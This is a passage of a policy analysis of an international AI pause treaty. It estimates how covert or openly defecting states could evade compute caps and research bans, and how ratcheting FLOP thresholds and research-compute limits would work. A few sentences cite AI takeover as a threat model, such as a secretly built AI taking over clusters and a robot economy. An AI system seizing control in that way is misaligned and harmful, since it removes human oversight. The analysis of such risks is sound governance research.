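Gan's follower cheats with its full research programme, which would be hard to hide. The *AI 2040* scenario, which sets out Plan A, includes a branch with more modest cheating, in which China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has some 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. The covert project reaches roughly the level of the best human experts in 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly estimates that a country hiding 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan put the chance of a covert project reaching expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%.

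These estimates baffled some readers. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2031 without the deal, about a year after the pause takes full effect, so they wondered why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

The modellers answer that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it, about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the survey figures in the AI Futures Model, that would give the project between a quarter and a ninth of the research effort, depending on whether compute also supplies the researchers. The project would need four to nine years to match one year's work at a leading laboratory, and at the end it would still lack the compute for equally large training runs. On those assumptions, an estimate of about a decade is reasonable.

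It stops being reasonable if the project can get its methods from everybody else. If public research improves training efficiency threefold a year, a project with a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' compute could, after about three years, train anything they could have trained when the deal began. At 1.7-fold a year, this would take about six years. For the shortage to last ten years, public efficiency would have to grow by less than 1.4-fold a year, which is well below the historical rate. This is one of Plan A's main reasons for letting chips grow while holding back algorithms, since methods, unlike chips, leak to covert projects.

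Plan A makes companies publish their research, so a covert project could see whatever progress the regulators allow. How much this would help is uncertain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the gains in training efficiency is proprietary, which suggests that methods spread more slowly than people often assume. But the study covers only models without reasoning training, on a limited set of benchmarks, and a duty to publish would remove the secrecy that slows the spread. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares phases of the same competitions and finds about 2.3 times as many new records when contestants could see the leading solutions as when they could not. A covert project that read everything and published nothing would get this benefit, though outsiders could not build on its discoveries.

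One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to ban publication and station Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and they are the two parties best able to use it in a covert project.

The assumed 500,000 H100-equivalents could easily be wrong. Plan A's modellers gave an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute for what China could divert with a year's preparation, before allowing for detection. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. So chips can go missing on the assumed scale even while governments are trying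 to control them. But that figure covers a whole country, and export controls don't give inspectors access to the buyer's data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) works from production records instead. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and much of the rest probably can too. That leaves about a million untraced chips, a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper considers a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal but does not rule out a secret one.

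Inspectors have several independent ways to look for such a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and aerial images, information from data centre suppliers, open sources and inspections of suspected sites. Whistleblowers could also reveal one. Research is harder to find than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and about half the innovations in Barnett's list needed less than that. Testing ideas at scale takes more chips and is easier to detect. A covert project would therefore be hardest to detect while it was looking for methods, which is when algorithmic overhang builds up.

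Another criticism is that a covert project might find a radically more efficient design, perhaps one closer to the brain. Asked about this, the modellers replied in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that such discoveries have rarely come from work with little compute, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair base rate, but it comes from the record of human researchers. A project that starts with AI systems able to do research could try far more ideas.

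The same hidden chips would also matter more if the rest of the world had fewer chips. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a defender of Plan A conceded that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under that plan but might give it a real advantage if the world had dismantled its chip industry. By 2040, such a project might have improved its methods ten- to a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research. A critic pointed out that most chips fail after about five years of use, so the project would also need a secret supply of new ones.

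### A large open defector

The commenter who gave the 10% estimate for a covert project also put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50%. On those numbers, an open collapse is the likelier danger, and the long timelines estimated for secret projects don't account for it.

A country that hosts licensed data centres can break out openly. If it held 60 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, the 10^28 FLOP run that takes a covert project 19 months would in theory take under five days. Preparing the run and spreading it over many sites would take longer than the run itself, but the country would have enough chips and could use every method that the rules had kept out of use.

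The main protection against an open breakout is that other countries would notice at once and could restart too, since they would have data centres and most of the same methods. The defector would gain only a head start, whose value depends on how fast AI is improving. At the 25-fold speed-up that Forethought estimates for 2033, a rival that took a month to respond would fall behind by about two years of progress at today's pace. Plan A's response includes a threat to destroy data centres. Without such a threat, a compliant country would need to keep teams and training plans ready for a restart, which would look much like preparing to cheat.

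A company that breaks out alone is in a weaker position than a country, because its government can cut off its electricity and prosecute its managers. Scher describes established AI companies as highly competent but known to inspectors and generally law-abiding. They become much more dangerous if their government protects them.

The small secret project and the large open defector could also be the same country. It could look for better methods in secret, on few chips, and later use them in data centres that it holds legally. The 500,000 hidden chips would then limit only how quickly it finds new methods. Its breakout time would depend on the methods it had already found and the chips everyone knew it had. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion raised a version of this scenario against Plan A, which leaves huge computing clusters and a large robot economy for a secretly built AI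 to take over.

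## Restricting efficiency research

A party that breaks out starts with whatever training methods people have found by then, so slower research during a pause would lengthen every breakout time. Governments could slow research by forbidding it or by limiting the computing power available for experiments. Either way, the overhang depends on the best method anyone knows, published or not.

### What a legal ban would cover

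The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs and also has an article restricting research. The article covers research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

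An international office would sort the restricted work into controlled and prohibited research. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the office's review. They would have to stop all prohibited research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The office could revise the boundary between the two categories as the field changed.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for doing it here. One is that AI training steadily becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks by two thirds every year. After two and a half years, a single H100 could train a model that initially required 16 H100-equivalents, the amount allowed outside monitored sites, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous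 too.

Another reason is that progress sometimes comes in large steps. The transformer alone contributed about as much as two years of average progress. If progress were steady, governments could see it weakening their treaty and respond in time, but they might get little warning of a sudden gain, especially one that made better use of inference or of further training on existing models.

The last reason concerns approaches to AI other than deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models. Scher and colleagues expect these would probably need far less computing power, so a treaty built around chips would stop working if one of them succeeded. They point out that today's models need much more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

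How far the ban would slow steady improvement depends on its wording. The draft covers work that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute that training needs. But 23 improvements of 5% each, none of them dramatic, multiply to a threefold gain. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make training more efficient. A parallel treaty text, *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits both qualifiers and also restricts all research into paradigms beyond machine learning. That version would cover the small gains, but inspectors would have to review far more work, much of it harmless.

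### Checking people as well as chips

Inspectors can't count ideas, so most of the draft's checks concern people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum, and no employment contract could stop them from reporting a violation. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if every member of the treaty's executive council approved. The council would start with only the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

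Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only methods from an approved list. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This check detects the use of a method more easily than its discovery, because a secret project could test ideas in runs too small to need approval and save what it found for later, which would add to the overhang.

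Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of the 5,000 but not of everyone able to run a small experiment, and about half the innovations catalogued in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* needed no more than eight H100s.

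Losing researchers might slow progress less than expected. According to the survey figures in the AI Futures Model, a hundred times as much labour yields only about three times the research effort. A ban that stopped 90% of researchers would therefore reduce research effort by only about 40%. If it also removed 90% of the compute used for experiments, research effort would fall by 77%. On these figures, a ban would work mostly by closing the large laboratories and keeping hidden projects short of chips. But this calculation assumes that researchers are interchangeable, and losing the few hundred best could do far more damage than losing an average tenth of the field.

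The law might also deter people whom inspectors never meet. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want legal, paid work, and suggest governments begin by restricting publication and funding. In the United States, a ban on publication could be unconstitutional. The courts have never settled whether the government may classify knowledge that private citizens produce. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the courts could settle the question. If courts struck down the ban on publication, a single result could still spread to every laboratory.

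Interviews and employment records don't cover research done by AI systems. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI development much through inference. They warned that if models became more capable, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive and harder to verify. In its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, METR attributed most of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI help with research. A ban signed now would therefore have to govern what models do on permitted chips. Otherwise, a small staff with many AI agents could replace much of the labour that the ban removed.

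### Limiting compute for experiments

Governments could instead let researchers study whatever they like but give them fewer chips to test their ideas on. Larsen and Dean published a proposal for this in November 2026. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it and which code, data and type of chip it used. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the share of its compute that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

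The proposal caps only the share of compute used for capabilities research. That includes final training runs, experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and any internal use of AI models to help with these. The cap therefore restricts research done by AI models as well as by humans, since the models run on the same chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.

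An auditor under this system has to decide whether a job serves capabilities research, but not whether the idea behind it is dangerous or new. That is much easier than the judgement a research ban requires, but still not easy, because much safety research also makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend erring on the side of counting harmless work as capabilities research. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible.

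Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of the judgement. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would then be funding work that its competitors could use. This removes much of the incentive to cheat, but any efficiency gain from the safety work would also be public, and a party that later broke out of the pause could use it.

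At Larsen and Dean's imaginary company, cutting the share of compute for capabilities research from 64% to 15% leaves researchers with 4.3 times less compute. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, with their value for OpenAI, efficiency eventually rises almost in proportion to experiment compute. A permanent 4.3-fold cut would therefore leave efficiency about four times lower than it would otherwise have been, which is roughly 15 months of progress if efficiency triples each year.

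The lag then stops growing because a cap on the share, unlike a limit on the total amount, lets research compute increase whenever the company buys more chips. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example with this equation: β = 1, and efficiency triples each year without a limit.

| Years | No limit | Share cut to 15%, chips still growing | Research compute frozen at its current amount | Share cut to 15%, then research compute frozen |
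|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 9× | 3× | 3.2× | 1.6× |
| 5 | 243× | 62× | 6.5× | 2.4× |
| 10 | 59,000× | 15,000× | 12× | 3.8× |

Over one year, cutting the share slows research more than freezing the total does, but over ten years it slows research far less. Chips could hardly sustain the necessary growth for a decade, so the largest numbers are unrealistic, but the contrast would remain with slower growth. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes the better design for a long pause, with a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

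All of this depends on compute being as important to research as the equation assumes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that people underrate its importance. METR estimates that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half, after allowing for the strong incentive a company has to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. Tadepalli infers this extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of what the company did. The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that formula, a 4.3-fold cut in experiment compute slows progress by about half. If AI systems did all the research labour and the cap also reduced their numbers 4.3-fold, progress would slow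 by more than three quarters.

An alternative is to restrict the AIs that do research, by letting companies use only models that are at least several months old for this work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) explain that the compute cap slows progress immediately, while the delay on new models has more of its effect later. They would combine the two. A delay alone would not limit experiment compute, so people could still test as many ideas as before.

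Cheating is easiest on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on research inputs therefore need verified accounts of compute use, even limits that don't mention compute. Larsen and Dean don't consider their basic audit robust enough, but they estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company could secretly use 21% of its compute for capabilities research instead of 15%. Based on the survey figures, this would raise its research effort by only about 14%.

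Efficiency research could also continue through customers. Under the cap, the imaginary company would spend about half its compute serving them, and a customer could use the models to look for better training methods or to generate training data and sell it back to the company. Lifland and colleagues would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. That would keep such data out of the company's own models, but customers could still discover and publish new methods. Even if companies had to spend all their compute on customers, their staff would still find ways to run models more cheaply.

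### Ten years of partial success

No restriction would stop all efficiency research, but slowing it could still greatly reduce the overhang because the gains compound. If efficiency triples each year, ten years of unrestricted research multiply it by 3^10, or about 59,000. Suppose a research ban and a compute limit together cut the logarithmic growth rate by 80%. Ten years would then bring as much progress as two years did before, a gain of 3^2, or ninefold. At the 12-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, the stored gain would fall from 4.4 years of ordinary growth to 0.9.

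| Share of the logarithmic rate removed | Gain after ten years, from 3× a year | Gain after ten years, from 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,000× | 10 billion× |
| 50% | 243× | 100,000× |
| 80% | 9× | 100× |
| 90% | 3× | 10× |
| 95% | 1.7× | 3.2× |

The result is sensitive to the original rate. Whitfill and colleagues derive a rate of about 3.5-fold a year from their comparison of open models, and slowing progress by 80% from that rate would leave a 12-fold gain. An 80% slowdown would also be hard to achieve. If the rate is proportional to research effort, the survey figures in the AI Futures Model imply that the number of researchers and their experiment compute would each have to fall by about 92%.

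Governments could also wrongly believe they had reached the target, because they would have to estimate the rate from research they could see. The covert project in the previous section has a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's compute, which gives it between a ninth and a quarter of the research effort. At a quarter of the old rate, it would improve efficiency 16-fold in ten years by itself. If it also used everything the permitted researchers found, and none of the discoveries overlapped, its improvement would be about 140-fold, while the official estimate would be ninefold. Some overlap is certain, so the true figure would be lower.

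The example also assumes that the restriction holds for all ten years. Even a temporary lapse would have permanent effects, because people can't unlearn a method once they know it. If the restriction failed for just one year and research returned to its old pace, the ten-year gain would be 22-fold instead of ninefold. If it failed after five years and nobody restored it, the gain would be 729-fold. Research might even run faster during a lapse than it did before the restriction, since the easier ideas that nobody had been allowed to pursue would remain undiscovered.

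A single invention could use up most of the margin. The transformer's 7.2-fold gain equals about 90% of the progress, measured logarithmically, allowed over a decade in the example. One such breakthrough on top of the ninefold gain would bring the total to 65-fold. Researchers either make an invention or they don't, so a restriction with an 80% chance of preventing a 7.2-fold invention leaves a 20% chance of the full gain. In the smooth calculation, a restriction that is 80% effective instead shrinks the gain to 1.5-fold. If a few large inventions account for most progress, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the outcome depends heavily on luck.

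Still, a 65-fold gain is about a thousandth of what unrestricted research would produce. Even an imperfect restriction could keep the overhang much smaller, provided no single discovery improved efficiency by a factor of thousands.

### New paradigms on small hardware

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects such a discovery. He thinks that large language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different paradigm, closer to the way the brain learns, eventually will. His main evidence is the human brain, whose outer layer, the cortex, seems to use roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. The design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people have used it to found companies and build rockets. Nobody has worked out how it learns.

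Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system of this kind from scratch would take about one gaming graphics chip, or a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Researchers would find the method by experimenting with toy models and sharing the results openly. Once they had developed it, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence. Byrnes expects researchers to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that surpasses people at nearly everything within two years, with perhaps 30 person-years of work. One reason is what Byrnes calls a neuroscience overhang. Some 100,000 papers already describe the brain in detail, and researchers could quickly use those details once they understood the brain's basic algorithm.

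If Byrnes is right, limits on experiment compute would barely affect the research behind the most important part of the overhang. Westover and Sheffield's definition would not cover this research because it needs so little compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict it, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be hard to detect. A ban on publication might slow the research, since the researchers learn from each other's papers. Byrnes thinks such work is so unlikely to be regulated that discussing it is a waste of time.

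There is little historical evidence for an efficiency gain of this size on small hardware. In the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared, a decade of improvements to language models had the same effect as multiplying compute by only 6.3. The largest gains appeared only at larger scales. If the next large gains also depend on scale, somebody who finds one in secret will still need a large cluster to benefit from it, and governments can look for the cluster. The discovery itself may not need one, since the transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips.

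In a note added to the post in July 2026, Byrnes attributes the long series of efficiency gains, to the extent they are real, to features specific to language models, particularly their reliance on data and compute. Byrnes can therefore accept that record and still deny that it applies to a brain-like system. This is a fair point, but it means the forecast rests mostly on Byrnes's own view of how the brain works.

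A common objection is that companies spend so much on AI that somebody would already have found a much better paradigm if one existed. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the profits would be large, but points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Byrnes adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find, so a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time. Byrnes thinks language models will help with the search for a better paradigm only as routine research tools.

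If language models do much of the searching, the search will need chips even if the new paradigm doesn't. Governments could then slow the search by limiting how many AI researchers run at once. They would have less influence over a lone human researcher with one good idea. Byrnes estimated that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, so a pause of two or three years might well end before the new paradigm appeared. But the halt Scher and colleagues have in mind could last for decades.

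## Lowering the cap as algorithms improve, and raising it in steps

Over decades, even slow research would erode a fixed compute cap. A ratcheting cap is meant to prevent this. If A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the cap took effect, the rule is:

permitted compute = original cap / A

When methods become three times as efficient, the cap allows developers only a third as many operations, so permitted effective compute stays at its original level.

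### From a moving ceiling to adjustable thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for such a cap in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a *TIME* article responding to the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He wanted to ban large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, shut down every large cluster of AI chips, and cap training compute at a level that would fall over the years to offset better algorithms. The passages that set out this plan don't specify where the cap should start or how fast it should fall.

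The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, does set starting numbers. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval above 10^22 FLOP, and allow at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI explains its choice in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI set the ban well below the frontier, at a run that costs about a million dollars. It also expected the treaty to take one to two years to come into force, with methods improving in the meantime. If efficiency triples every year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then be equivalent to a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when the treaty was drafted, which is around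 the level of DeepSeek-R1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same run would be equivalent to 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and much of the safety margin would be gone before the cap took effect.

The treaty's technical body would test newly trained models that are legal under the treaty to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve, and the body's director-general would propose new thresholds rather than follow a schedule of reductions. In an emergency the director-general could change the thresholds at once, but only for thirty days. After that the change would need approval from the executive council, where the United States and China each have a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a simple majority of a 15-member council approve the change. The veto probably makes the treaty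 easier for both powers to accept, but it also lets either one keep the cap too high by blocking a reduction.

Permitted effective compute keeps growing until the cap is lowered. If the cap changed only at the treaty's review conferences, held every three years, permitted effective compute would grow 27-fold between conferences at the threefold annual rate. A thirty-day delay would let it grow by only 9%.

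### How fast the cap would fall

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. The table shows how soon a year-long run on that cluster, or on one consumer graphics card a tenth as fast as an H100, could match much larger runs that use today's methods. The 10^28 FLOP run is the one that would train the hypothetical dangerous system from the discussion of breakout.

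| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ratcheting cap falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s can match a 10^24 run | 16 H100s can match a 10^28 run | One consumer card can match a 10^28 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (threefold, with the pace halved) | 8.4 years | 2.9 years | 20 years | 29 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 1.5 years | 9.8 years | 14 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 0.7 years | 4.7 years | 6.9 years |
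| 60× | 1.1 years | 0.4 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an unmonitored cluster could therefore match today's banned run in a year and a half. The cluster's run would still be illegal, because it would use far more than 10^22 FLOP, but no inspector would be watching.

The higher rates are a better guide to the 10^24 column, because dozens of models at that level already exist and a cheater could train on their outputs. The lower rates are better for the 10^28 system, since nobody has built one and there are no outputs to train on. With either set of rates, the dates for the consumer card are probably too early, because the card's memory would limit the size of the model and improvements that work best in large runs would help less in a run of about 10^21 operations.

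Scher and colleagues assume, more generously, that the 16 chips run 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, and find that the chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI finds this somewhat reassuring, because such a run would be unprecedentedly long and somebody might detect it. But if methods keep improving, nobody would train for two years. If methods improve threefold a year, a cheater could wait about nine months, train for eleven months with the better methods to get the same result, and finish more than four months before a rival who had started at once.

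Once the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP, it equals the threshold below which the treaty lets anyone train without asking permission. MIRI chose that threshold so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. A single H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation would exceed it, so further reductions would restrict people who own one or two chips.

The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate as the cap, which would make enforcement much harder. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI already doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters of 16.

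### The gap widens as the cap falls

Lowering the cap as algorithms improve keeps legal models from getting more capable but lets the overhang grow. Suppose again that the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, one developer has enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and five years of slowed research make algorithms 16 times as efficient.

| Rule for the five years | Permitted compute at the end (FLOP) | Effective compute of the best new legal model | Effective compute of the strongest possible model | Gap |
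|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 100× |
| Ratcheting cap, chips kept | 6.4 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1,600× |
| Ratcheting cap, chips cut 16-fold | 6.4 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100× |
| Research stopped completely | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100× |

If developers keep their chips, the strongest possible model is the same under the fixed cap and the ratcheting cap. The ratchet only changes how much of the improvement people get during the pause and how much they could get all at once later. The ratchet is worth using if the dangerous level of capability lies between 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 in effective compute, because a fixed cap would let developers reach that level legally. If the dangerous level is higher, the ratchet makes legal models worse and the eventual jump larger without preventing any dangerous models during those five years.

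To keep the gap from widening, governments would have to remove chips as fast as methods improve. In this example that means removing about 42% of the stock every year, or two thirds if efficiency tripled annually. Waiting for chips to wear out would not be enough, because if a fifth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, the losses would offset an efficiency gain of only 1.25-fold a year. Yudkowsky's plan avoided much of the problem by shutting down the large clusters, whereas the draft treaty lets them run existing models. The treaty's executive council may limit chip production, but the stated aim is to allow replacement and modest expansion, so the stock wouldn't shrink.

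*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, proposes setting the limits by breakout time, the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The target is two to three years, because the estimate could be badly wrong and the aim is to be confident of at least one year. If somebody leaked a more efficient method, the authority could order developers to destroy their best permitted model and fall back on the one before. It could also reduce the number of chips each developer may hold. In the post's example, a weaker starting model might give the same breakout time as a stronger one with half as many chips.

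This is closer to what governments care about than a limit on training runs. It is also harder to calculate, because regulators would have to estimate how long it would take to reach a capability that nobody has reached. The post's author thinks fully autonomous self-improvement is one or two years away at current rates, so two to three years of breakout time would probably require destroying the strongest existing models, tightly limiting chips, or both.

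### Estimating the rate and dealing with old models

To keep capability constant, regulators need to know how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If they cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year while efficiency grows tenfold, legal models improve as if compute had risen 3.3-fold a year, or 37-fold over three years. If efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year, each year's best new legal model is weaker than the last, and after three years it has about a fifth of the intended effective compute.

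Lowering the cap too quickly would do less harm than lowering it too slowly, because people could still use existing models. It would mainly hurt developers of new specialised models, though the draft treaty allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulators measure algorithmic progress instead of assuming a rate. An expert panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. Regulators would need the power to act quickly. The paper cites the European Commission, which can update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. The paper also recommends a large safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

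Such tests detect only the methods that developers use openly. Under the draft treaty, monitored runs may use only approved techniques, so their results could stay flat for years while secret researchers made rapid progress. The cap on monitored runs strictly wouldn't need to fall, because their methods wouldn't improve. The reductions would matter for small runs and clusters that nobody watches. MIRI accepts two gambles in the treaty, that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known before the treaty, and that nobody can do it with 10^22 FLOP and whatever methods people discover illegally afterwards. For the smaller run to match the larger one, secret methods would have to become a hundred times as efficient, which would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled every year.

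The ratchet formula is harder to apply when a new method's gain depends on the size of the run. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a new method makes compute 100 times as effective in a run of that size but only 10 times as effective in a run of 10^22, with a smooth curve between. A regulator who measured the gain at 10^24 and divided the cap by 100 would lower it to 10^22, where developers would get only a tenth of the intended effective compute. The correct cap would be about 4.6 × 10^22, a 22-fold cut, so this mistake is on the safe side. But a regulator who tested the method only in small runs and divided by 10 would set the cap at 10^23, where the method makes compute about 32 times as effective, and legal models would improve as if compute had tripled.

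Lowering the cap on new training would not affect models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training helps, but better post-training methods would achieve more within that limit every year, so governments would have to lower it too. Scher and colleagues also note that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better on a critical test without any training.

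Destroying models, as *AI breakout time* proposes, could help here, but only with models whose developers have kept them private. Other countries also couldn't be sure it had worked, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, and ordinary training leaves copies on many different chips.

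These problems matter less if the policy doesn't rely on the threshold alone. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. An outdated filter would still miss dangerous small runs, but regulators could consider more than size when judging the runs it caught. This approach suits ordinary regulation better than a halt, which is meant to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all.

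### When control over compute stops working

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training an advanced model must take a large cluster that inspectors can monitor, and the models that people can train below the threshold must be harmless. Lowering the threshold over time protects the second condition, but better methods keep weakening the first by shrinking the cluster needed. Barnett gives the example of a single consumer graphics chip being able to train a catastrophically dangerous model, at which point control would probably be infeasible.

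Control could fail sooner if people learned to train one model across many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, could together perform 2 × 10^25 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, 20 times the treaty's limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might hide the transfers.

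Lowering the cap could also fail if a model that has already been trained could automate AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. A lower cap would then do little to slow the development of better methods, and governments would have to monitor how people use even small clusters.

Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but the spread of chips as only difficult to reverse. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so nobody can say where the point of no return lies. In the table of falling caps, changing the assumed requirement from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP moves the date for 16 H100s from 1.5 years to almost ten years at the threefold rate. This uncertainty is a strong argument for acting early, but a government that does so could give up a great deal of useful AI to avoid a danger that was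 still a decade away. Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well.

### Raising the cap in steps

If the pause succeeds, governments will eventually want to end it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for doing so, such as years of successful alignment research, agreement among experts that the resulting methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The AI Impacts post on overhang recommends planning from the start for what comes after a ceiling, and describes a ceiling that rises gradually, or a system of safety audits, as better than a ceiling that simply ends.

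The time a gradual exit takes depends on how much progress is stored up and how fast governments are willing to release it:

years to release = log(stored gain) / log(permitted growth per year)

Releasing a 16-fold gain at a rate of threefold a year takes 2.5 years. In the example with the ratcheting cap, governments could raise the cap 1.73-fold every six months, and five steps would take it from 6.4 × 10^22 back to 10^24 FLOP. The six months between steps would leave time for a training run of three or four months and then some testing.

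This assumes that methods stop improving once the exit begins. If they keep improving, developers gain from both the new methods and the higher cap, so governments have to raise the cap more slowly to keep total growth at threefold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain during the exit | Yearly rise in the cap | Time to release the stored 16× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 2.5 years |
| 1.7× | 1.7× | 5 years |
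| 3× | None | Never |

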